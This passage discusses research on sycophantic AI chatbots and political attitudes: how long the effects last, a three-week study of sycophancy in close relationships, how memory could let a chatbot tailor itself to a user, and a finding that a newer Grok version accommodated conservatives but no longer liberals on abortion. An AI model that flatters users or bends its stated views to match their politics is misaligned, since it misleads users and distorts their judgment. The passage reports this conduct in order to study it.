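The effects of long-term use are mostly unknown. The political conversations lasted minutes, and their effects on warmth towards the parties faded within about a month, though daily use could renew them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week study for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but it concerned close relationships, not politics. A chatbot with a year of a user's political remarks in memory could adapt to that user far more closely than one with no record of them.

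A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may also change during a long study. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.
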